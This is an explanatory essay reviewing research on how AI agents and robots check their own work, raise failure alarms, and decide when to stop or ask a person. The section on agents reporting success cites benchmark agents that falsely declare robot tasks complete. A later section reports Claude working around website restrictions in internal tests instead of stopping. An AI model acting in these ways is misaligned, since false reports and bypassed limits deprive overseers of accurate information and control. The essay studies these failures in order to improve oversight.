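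*STAGE-Claw* (2026), a test of agents on everyday office tasks, found missing, incomplete or misdirected changes to tools such as calendars and email in 95.4% of failed runs, and verification failures in 59.2%. Most failed runs had several faults, so these figures don't show how many would have succeeded if the agent had read back its changes.

Where an agent looks also matters. According to *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), successful agents looked up the current state before changing it, and afterwards checked the effect the user cared about. After turning on captions, for example, they looked at a preview of the captions and not just at the setting. Better agents may do more of everything, so this doesn't prove that checking caused their success.

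### A familiar scene, misread

A novelty detector compares a network's internal response to an input with its responses to training examples, and raises an alarm if the new response is unusual. This can warn a robot that its camera is dirty or that it has entered a kind of room it has never seen.

But a model may classify some unfamiliar inputs correctly and others wrongly, as *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) points out. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many detectors measure whether an input produces unusual features inside the network, rather than whether the input itself is unfamiliar. The two can differ because a network may never have learned the features that would distinguish a new kind of object.

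Suppose the repair robot has seen thousands of brackets with two cables behind them, and today the live cable comes out exactly where the dead one usually does. The software confidently labels the live cable as dead. A novelty detector raises no alarm, because the lighting is good and the picture resembles the training pictures. The next day, the detector might well raise an alarm over a bracket of an unusual colour, although the robot has labelled both cables correctly.

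Surgical misidentification is largely an error of this kind. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes scoring a model's ability to spot unfamiliar inputs together with its ability to anticipate its own errors, since a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

### Failure alarms in robots

A robot's policy is the network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Failure detectors for policies usually score each moment of a run and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

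Many robots plan a short sequence of movements, then plan again before finishing it. A detector can compute a score by comparing the parts of the two plans that overlap, and a large difference suggests the robot is unsure. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses a version of this method as a baseline for its own detector. The method needs no examples of failure, but it can miss a robot that consistently reaches for the wrong cable, because that robot's plans will agree.

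Researchers set the threshold from earlier runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) takes the highest score in each calibration run and sets the threshold so that 90% of these peaks fall below it. If the calibration runs are all successful and new runs resemble them, about one successful run in ten will set off a false alarm. *FailureSpot* varies the threshold over the course of a run because scores naturally rise and fall as a robot moves through a task. It sets the threshold using successful runs of familiar tasks, then tests the detector on unfamiliar tasks, where the intended false-alarm rate is not guaranteed.

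Both papers also measure when the alarm comes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* divides the time of the first alarm by the length of the longest run of that task, so 0.4 means the alarm came after two-fifths of that length. It warns that this number can mislead by itself, since a useless detector that raises an alarm at the start of every run would get a perfect score. *FailureSpot* marks when each failure began, so the alarm time can be compared with the start of the failure. For a robot about to cut something, the time between the alarm and the cut would be more useful.

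An alarm also doesn't identify what has gone wrong. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested whether a detector could name the type of failure after its own first alarm. On a real robot with five possible failure types, one version was right 54.3% of the time on tasks it had been trained on and 21.7% of the time on new tasks. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and two other versions did worse than that on new tasks.

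### Agents that report success anyway

The clearest recent measurements come from *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which tested general-purpose AI models controlling robot arms. It gave two agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra, 30 simulated tasks, such as building a house of blocks from a picture or inserting a graphics card. Each agent had to decide when it had finished. A separate program judged the result, and the agent did not see the verdict.

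| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the agent declared complete | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Of those declarations, false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Of failed runs, declared complete | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| Of false declarations, made without looking again | 69.7% | 92.1% |
| Of false declarations, caught by a fresh judge | 70.2% | 80.9% |

These figures imply that Claude Code succeeded in about 70% of all its runs and in 74% of the runs it declared complete. Its declaration therefore added very little information about whether a run had succeeded, much like the surgeons' reports of the critical view in Tel Aviv.

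The fresh judge was a model that had taken no part in the run and saw only the last pictures the agent had received. It recognised most of the failures, so those pictures usually contained the evidence. But a judge that rejected everything would catch every false claim that a task was finished, so the judge's value also depends on how often it would reject a task the agent had finished.

Bai and colleagues also tried checking each grasp and placement separately. These checks matched human judgements 97.3% of the time for grasps and 80.0% for placements, but they barely helped. The paper's percentages imply that 16 of 60 runs failed without the checks, and that the agent declared 14 of those 16 complete. When the agent received a report of each failed action, it still declared 13 of 16 failed runs complete. When the software also retried failed actions, 20 runs failed and the agent declared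 15 of them complete. Differences this small could be due to chance. Someone also has to check the finished house, because an agent can carry out every movement correctly and still build the wrong one.

Some failures were hard to see. A T-shirt folded 2 cm out of line was off by only about eight pixels in the main camera's image. A second camera helps only if the two cameras' position estimates agree closely enough, and on the real robot their estimates for the same object sometimes differed by 1.5 cm. A check that treated every such gap as an error would raise frequent false alarms, but one that tolerated these gaps would miss smaller mistakes.

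Time also limits how often an agent can check. The simulation counted each model reply as taking eight seconds, and some events lasted only 16 to 20 seconds, so a model could look only twice during them. Any faster checks need to run in the robot's own software.

### What the SRT-H robot checked

A robot at Johns Hopkins University came closer to the surgical problem. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the robot clipped and cut the duct and artery on all eight pig gallbladders in the test without a person taking over. The gallbladders had been removed from the animals, and the robot had not seen them in training. People still loaded the clips and changed the tools, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a newsletter summary of the work. Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%.

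The robot uses two networks. Every three seconds, the first, a planner, takes the five latest pictures from the main camera and produces the next step, a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag for whether a correction is needed. The second network turns the corrective instruction into movement if the flag is on, and the next step if it is off.

The *SRT-H* (2025) project page shows the planner correcting three kinds of mistake. The gripper missed the gallbladder, the clip applier overshot its target, and in one case the applier approached both tubes at once until the planner directed it to one. The newsletter reports that the planner was 97% accurate on the next step, 95% on the correction flag and 70% on the corrective instruction. The robot can recover from some wrong corrections because the planner checks the scene again three seconds later.

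The robot learned to fix these errors of position from recordings in which people deliberately put the instruments in the wrong place and then recovered. Axel Krieger, who led the work, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team had to predict the robot's mistakes and add them to the training data by hand.

People had already verified the anatomy, so the robot did not have to. According to *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people dissected each of the 34 organs used for the training data until they had the critical view of safety, and discarded about 10% of the organs because the duct and artery crossed or branched abnormally. This left the robot with two separate tubes, which another robot arm held nearly upright. The instructions call them the "left tube", typically the cystic duct, and the "right tube", typically the artery.

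Confusing these two tubes would do little harm, since the robot clips and cuts both. The dangerous mistake is to cut a third structure, the common bile duct. A clamp closed the open end of the cystic duct to stop bile running out, which suggests that the common bile duct was no longer attached. If the team prepared the eight test organs in the same way, the robot never had to tell the cystic duct from the common bile duct, which surgeons can fail to do.

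### Later surgical robots

In July 2025, Krieger said the next step was to test SRT-H on live pigs, but no such trial seems to have appeared. A year later, *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) described gallbladder removals in live pigs, including confirmation of the critical view. Cockerill (2026) reports in *World First* that surgeons controlled those robots throughout. The robots therefore did not identify anything themselves.

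In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) in Seoul trained a robot to remove the appendix from live rabbits. The robot completed three of four operations. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped it before it touched any tissue, and a surgeon completed the operation.

The robot had to track which phase of the operation it was in, and this part of its world model failed. In earlier trials on a rabbit cadaver, the phase-tracking network typically indicated within about ten seconds that the operation had reached the final cut. The designers had allowed it only to move forward through the phases, so it could not correct the mistake. In the live rabbits, its estimate matched the surgeon's at only 24.6% of steps, so the surgeon set the phase with a key press. In simulation, replacing the correct phase with such a network's estimate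 reduced the rate of successful tissue lifts from 81% to 31%.

Before the robot could apply the current that cuts tissue, five conditions had to hold. The request had to be strong enough and come twice in a row, the jaws had to be closed, the system had to be armed, and a person had to enable it. They guard against an accidental burn, but none of them tests whether the tissue between the jaws is the appendix.

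In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) present a model that could support a better check. It takes a picture of the operation and a robot's planned movements, and generates video of what should happen over roughly the next second. The model is meant to screen robot policies before real trials, so the team tested it by comparing policies' success rates in the generated video with their success rates on real robots. For gallbladder surgery, the real-robot results were those already reported for SRT-H. Nobody seems to have used the model during an operation to compare the predicted video with the real one.

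### An illustrative example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent makes a serious identification error in 0.4% of cases, and a check follows every identification. One check uses different evidence and catches 90% of the errors. Another uses the same picture, is affected by the same illusion, and catches 10%. Both also raise false alarms in 5% of the cases where the agent was right.

| In 100,000 cases | Different evidence | Same illusion |
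|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 360 | 40 |
| Errors left | 40 (0.04%) | 360 (0.36%) |
| False alarms | 4,980 | 4,980 |
| Alarms that are right | 6.7% | 0.8% |
| Cases the check judges correctly | 95.0% | 94.7% |

The better check leaves one-ninth as many errors as the other, but the two checks have almost the same overall accuracy because errors are so rare. A developer who tested them only on ordinary cases could easily pick the worse one. To tell them apart, the developer needs a collection of cases in which the agent was wrong.

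Even with the better check, only about 7% of alarms are correct, so it matters a lot how much effort the agent needs to respond to one. For half the alarms to be correct, the check's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.36%.

### Making a check more independent

The obvious way to get a second opinion is to ask another model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out when this helps. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

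p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both will accept the same false claim 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, which the team found for pairs from the same model family using one method, that rises to 4.2%. Switching to a model from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26 and the shared errors to 3.3%. Keeping the same family but halving the checker's error rate lowers shared errors more, to 2.9%.

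In the team's data, from 15 open models judging true and false statements, mixing model families made almost no difference to how often models accepted the same false claims. The rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' internal activity and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Shared mistakes may become more common as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for more accurate models and for models from one developer.

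A new kind of measurement should help more than a second look at the same picture, since a voltage reading, for example, doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the picture. This is mostly an argument from first principles. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a checker with a new kind of measurement catches more of an agent's misidentifications than a checker given the same cases with only the original picture.

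A checker can also be blinded, meaning it is not told what the agent concluded. The fresh judge in the robot test comes closest to this. For Codex, the judge was a fresh instance of the same model, and it still caught 80.9% of the false declarations, so a fresh start can help even without a different model. But unlike the agent, the judge had only one job, to decide whether the task was done. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give the same judge the same pictures with and without the agent's conclusion, and nobody seems to have done this with robots or computer-using agents.

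The wording of the question may matter too. Surgeons recognised 21% of the injuries visible on routine cholangiograms, but 94% of those visible on cholangiograms they took because they suspected an injury, though suspicion was not the only difference between the two groups. Merely asking AI models to be more careful does little, as the tests with altered pictures showed.

Gorbett and colleagues put both a claim and its opposite to each model. A model that accepts both "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" must be wrong about one of them, and this can be detected without knowing which is true. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the team found that this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted, depending on the dataset. The rest were consistent mistakes, in which both models accepted the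 false claim and rejected the true one. An agent that has thoroughly misread a scene would make this kind of mistake, for example by saying that a live cable is dead and denying that it is live.

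## When should an agent stop or hand over, and do current agents do so?

An agent should stop when continuing would, on average, turn out worse than stopping. Stopping can therefore be right even when the agent's picture of the world is probably correct. Current agents sometimes pause to ask a person, but in recent tests most rarely asked, and many of their questions were about the wrong thing.

### The simplest stopping rule

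Suppose that stopping costs C, for example the time an engineer needs to answer a question, and that acting on a false picture costs L. If the probability that the picture is false is p, acting costs pL on average. Stopping costs C whether the picture is false or not. The agent should therefore stop when pL is greater than C, or

p > C / L

If L is a hundred times C, the threshold is 1%. In the earlier example with invented numbers, alarms from the better check were right about 7% of the time. Stopping at 100 such alarms loses 100C, and 93 of the stops are unnecessary, but ignoring the alarms loses 7L, or 700C. Alarms from the weaker check were right only 0.8% of the time, which is below the threshold, so the agent should ignore them and might as well not run that check.

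The rule assumes that stopping always prevents the loss. If stopping prevents only a fraction s of losses, the threshold rises to C / (sL). For example, if a person catches half of the errors an agent brings to them, each stop prevents half as much loss on average.

The rule also needs a realistic value of p. An agent's own confidence is a poor source, because it can be just as high when the agent is wrong. A better estimate would come from how often a check's alarms have been right in staged tests.

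### Undoing, waiting and looking again

If the agent can undo an action, L is only the effort of undoing it. If restoring a deleted folder from a backup takes twice as much effort as asking first, the threshold is 50%, and the agent should usually act without asking. If restoring the folder takes less effort than asking, the agent should never ask.

Few actions seem to need the strict threshold. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions that agents took through Claude's public API, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Claude itself classified each action in isolation. A mistake can be reversed only if someone notices it in time, and surgeons usually don't notice a bile duct injury during the operation.

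Delay raises C. If the engineer has gone home and the work must wait until morning, C might be ten times as large, which raises the threshold from 1% to 10%. A 7% chance of error then no longer justifies stopping. C stays lower if the agent can work on another part of the task while it waits.

Often the agent can also look again before deciding. Suppose p is 7%, L is 100C, and a further test gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where the picture is right. The agent stops if the test raises an alarm, and acts if a pass brings the chance of error below 1%.

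| Errors the test catches | Chance of error after a pass | Average cost, without the test itself | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.8% | 1.00C | Nothing |
| 90% | 0.8% | 0.81C | 0.19C |
| 99% | 0.08% | 0.19C | 0.81C |

The test that catches half the errors is useless here, because the agent would stop even after a pass. The test that catches 99% is worth running even if the loss from running it is three quarters of the loss from stopping. All three rows are based on the assumption that the test's mistakes are unrelated to whatever caused the first alarm.

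*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) has a robot make a version of this calculation. To find an object a person has described, the robot searches through possible sequences of actions and questions, weighing what each would reveal against the effort it would take. The paper compares this with a simpler method, conformal prediction, in which the robot asks whenever more than one object remains plausible.

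### How conformal prediction decides when to ask

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores, even unreliable ones, into a list of options that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. Suppose a developer has 19 practice cases with known answers. For each case, the developer records how far the model's score for the correct option fell short of 100%, then sorts these shortfalls from smallest to largest. If the 18th is 70 points, then in a new case the robot keeps every option that the model scores at 30% or more.

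If the new case comes from the same population as the practice cases, its own shortfall is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the first 18 is 18/20, so the list will contain the correct option at least 90% of the time. In symbols, with an allowed error rate of ε,

P(correct option is in the list) ≥ 1 − ε

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used this to decide when a robot should ask a person. In one example, someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". If only one option passes the threshold, the robot carries it out. If several pass, it shows them to the person and asks. They called the method KnowNo and calibrated it on 400 practice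 cases.

They tested it on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes. The robot completed 74% of its 50 trials, against a target of 75%. A robot that never asked for help completed 38%. The robot asked for help in 92% of the trials. The researchers had withheld some of the person's tastes, so it often had no way to work out the answer.

A less able model can reach the same target by asking for help more often. In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, the team's main model asked for help in 67% of cases, while GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain option letters, asked in 86%.

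Later work has tried to reduce the number of requests. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a small language model to keep its lists short. In a simulated grid of rooms and objects, with a target of 95%, the model asked at every step before any training, at 12.7% of steps after ordinary training, and at 9.7% after the new training.

| Target | Steps at which the model asked | Missions completed without asking | Missions correct, with help |
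|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.0% | 92.2% | 97.0% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 70.3% | 97.6% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 49.8% | 98.7% |
| 96% | 13.3% | 38.3% | 99.0% |

The model exceeded its target every time. Raising the target from 85% to 96% improved the results by only two percentage points, but someone had to help in most missions instead of one in thirteen. Whether that is worthwhile depends on C and L, which the method doesn't take into account.

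KnowNo also assumes that the robot can carry out whatever step the person picks. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. Its robot generates several possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, and has a vision-language model choose among the outcomes or answer "none of the above". If one outcome remains, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks a question, which takes the person a few seconds. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and demonstrate the movement, which takes far longer. Without calibration, the vision-language model sometimes picked a faulty movement when it should have rejected them all.

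### What the guarantee covers and what breaks it

The guarantee is an average over all cases. A robot with a 95% target may fail in one case out of 20, and the method does not control which one. If the repair robot misidentifies a cable in 0.4% of cases, it can cut the wrong cable in all of them without asking and still meet the target. Xiang and colleagues found the same weakness in average limits for surgical video. The remedy is similar, since the developer would need a separate set of practice cases in which the robot tends to misidentify the cable.

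Ren and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the language model receiving a correct description of the scene. If the camera software mislabels the metal bowl as plastic, every option on the list will be based on that mistake, and the robot may be confident enough not to ask. KnowNo therefore handles unclear instructions well but offers little protection against misperception. The guarantee also depends on the person answering correctly.

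The practice cases also have to resemble real use. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated language models that answered alone, then showed them messages in which other models all agreed on a wrong answer. The share of lists containing the correct answer fell from 90% to 74%, although the questions had not changed. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) shows, in tests of eight small models, that the stated reliability can also become much too high without an attacker, when a change is made to how a model runs after calibration, such as storing its numbers less precisely to save memory.

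A robot can still perform well when the guarantee no longer applies. Wang and colleagues moved their model to a miniature street scene with traffic cones and fire hydrants and kept the old threshold. The robot completed 98.1% of 80 missions correctly and asked less often than before, though a developer could not have known this in advance.

### Do agents ask, or do they guess?

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often leave out something they want. On information-finding tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases. The models asked 609 questions in total. Only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to what the user wanted.

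How often agents asked the user depended heavily on the user's wording. When the task involved taking an action and the user asked to review it first, agents asked in 78% of cases, mostly to confirm, compared with 16% when the user told them to go ahead. An instruction to check in therefore works, at least for confirmations, but the user has to know beforehand that a check will be necessary.

Asking better questions may matter more than asking often. *ClarEval* (2026) removes information from programming tasks to see whether coding agents notice. It penalises redundant questions because one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a way to find precise questions. The agent writes a program for each possible answer to a question, runs the programs, and asks the question only if they behave differently. This applies the rule that an observation has value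 only if it could change the decision.

Anthropic analysed half a million sessions of real use of its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to figures from the study quoted by the software company Cosmic.

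| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Claude also classified the reasons for stopping. The data end in early 2026, so they cover older models than *PersonaCUABench* does. Most stops in the table are about what the user wants or permits. Only the diagnostic stops, about a fifth of the total, could plausibly reveal that the agent has misread the system it is working on.

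Most of this evidence concerns missing information, such as an unspecified file format, which an agent can in principle notice. An agent that has mistaken the customer database for the test database sees no gap in its information and has no obvious question to ask, so a model that improved on all these tests might still delete the wrong database.

### When the agent knows and carries on

An agent may also understand its situation correctly and still not stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways it should not have. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web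 access for its internal evaluations.

These cases differ from misidentification. A restriction is a clear sign to stop, and an agent that works around one has usually noticed it, so better cameras or a second sensor would not have helped. The surgical counterpart is plan continuation.

Researchers often can't tell from the outcome alone which failure occurred. An agent that deletes the wrong files may have misread the folder or ignored a warning about it. Researchers can separate the two by correcting what the agent believes about its situation and running the same situation again. If the agent now stops, the false belief was probably the cause. In a September 2026 assessment of earlier security incidents, Anthropic made it clearer to a model that its surroundings were real, not simulated, and the model still continued. In some of the incidents, however, models had tried to stop.

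These two failures need different remedies. An agent that misperceives needs independent evidence, while one that notices the problem but carries on needs different training, or a limit that the software enforces whatever the agent decides, such as a database account without permission to delete.

### Handing over in a driverless car

When a driverless car's software can't continue safely in traffic, the car is supposed to reach a "minimal-risk condition", which usually means stopping in the safest place it can reach. Many companies also use remote assistance. The car sends camera pictures and a question to a person in an office, such as whether it may drive around a parked lorry. The person answers or suggests a route, while the software keeps steering and braking.

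Stopping and handing over both depend on the car detecting that it has a problem. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless taxi company Waymo from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and a separate incident on Highway 280 had involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, mentions a video of a Waymo trying to pass patrol cars that were holding back traffic in a police traffic break.

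It is unclear whether the cars failed to detect the closure or detected it and misjudged where they could drive. Either way, they didn't stop or get help in time to stay out. That three cars entered the same closure is consistent with a shared fault, since cars in a fleet run largely the same software.

The DMV called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety. It noted that they had continued despite an earlier restriction and the corrective steps that followed similar incidents in May. Waymo then paused freeway rides both in and outside California. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its cars continued to drive on city streets.

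This stop applied to a whole fleet and did not require any car to detect that its own perception might be wrong. The regulator counted incidents and required Waymo to show it had taken effective corrective action before resuming. The stop disrupted travel fairly little, because passengers could still use slower roads. But a regulator can act only after cars have driven among road workers, so this kind of stop can't replace one that the car makes itself.

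### When stopping is dangerous

A car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind. If r is the chance that stopping causes a loss as large as the one it is meant to prevent, the agent should stop only when

p > C / L + r

Suppose, with invented numbers, that C / L is 1%. On a quiet street, where r is close to zero, the car should stop if the chance that its picture is wrong exceeds about 1%. In a fast lane, where r might be 3%, the threshold is 4%. A car with a 2% chance of error should stop on the street but keep moving in the fast lane, at least until it reaches the shoulder.

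The agent also has to choose how to stop, and it bases that choice on the same perception that may be wrong. The Cruise taxi, for example, misclassified a collision and then dragged the pedestrian while pulling forward.

Software agents can face the same difficulty. An agent that stops halfway through a bank transfer, after debiting one account but before crediting the other, leaves the records wrong until someone repairs them. A surgeon can't simply stop while a patient is bleeding, either. In each case it's safer to check earlier, while stopping would do little harm, such as before the first account is debited or before the car reaches the cones. Developers can also make stopping safer, for example by having the database cancel the whole transfer unless both halves succeed.

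### The person who receives the request

Handing over a decision takes up someone else's limited time and attention. In the earlier example, the better check raised 5,340 alarms in 100,000 cases, and 360 of them were right. If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all would take 445 hours, or about an hour and a quarter per error found.

People also find it hard to stay alert when 14 out of 15 alarms are false. If the person caught only 70% of the errors, they would miss 108, which would raise the number of errors left from the 40 that the check had missed to 148. The threshold for asking would rise from 1% to 1.4%. Extra requests can therefore make an agent less safe if they tire the person who also has to answer the important ones.

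Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but Anthropic found that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

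That is plausible, but the figures don't measure how carefully users were watching. Users also interrupted for reasons unrelated to safety, such as Claude being slow. A record of approvals doesn't show whether the user read the requests, either. If 0.8% of a coding agent's actions were irreversible, a user who approved each action would approve about 124 reversible actions for every irreversible one. An agent that asked only about irreversible actions would give the user far less reason to approve requests without reading them.

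The content of the request also matters. Suppose the agent with the wrong database asks, "Shall I delete the test database?" The engineer does want the test database deleted, so will probably say yes. The question states the agent's mistaken belief as fact and omits the evidence that would expose it.

A more useful request would show the connected server's identifier next to the one the engineer supplied, and the time of the latest customer record. It would also include what the agent has already changed, whether the next step can be undone, how long the decision can wait, and what will happen if nobody replies. The agent could give its own conclusion last, or only after the engineer has answered, for the same reason that a surgeon might at first withhold an opinion from a colleague.

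A person with only seconds to respond can choose from KnowNo's short list of options, but the list can hide a misidentification. If the repair robot has mislabelled a cable and asks whether to cut "the dead cable" at the bracket or further along, both answers are wrong. A person who sees only those two options can't notice the mistake. KnowNo's fifth option, "an option not listed here", helps only if the request includes the camera picture or the voltage reading.

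The reply can also be wrong. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with what the task required, and agents that received such an answer scored 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others. If the engineer replies that the server is the right one but the identifiers still don't match, the agent should point out the mismatch and wait.
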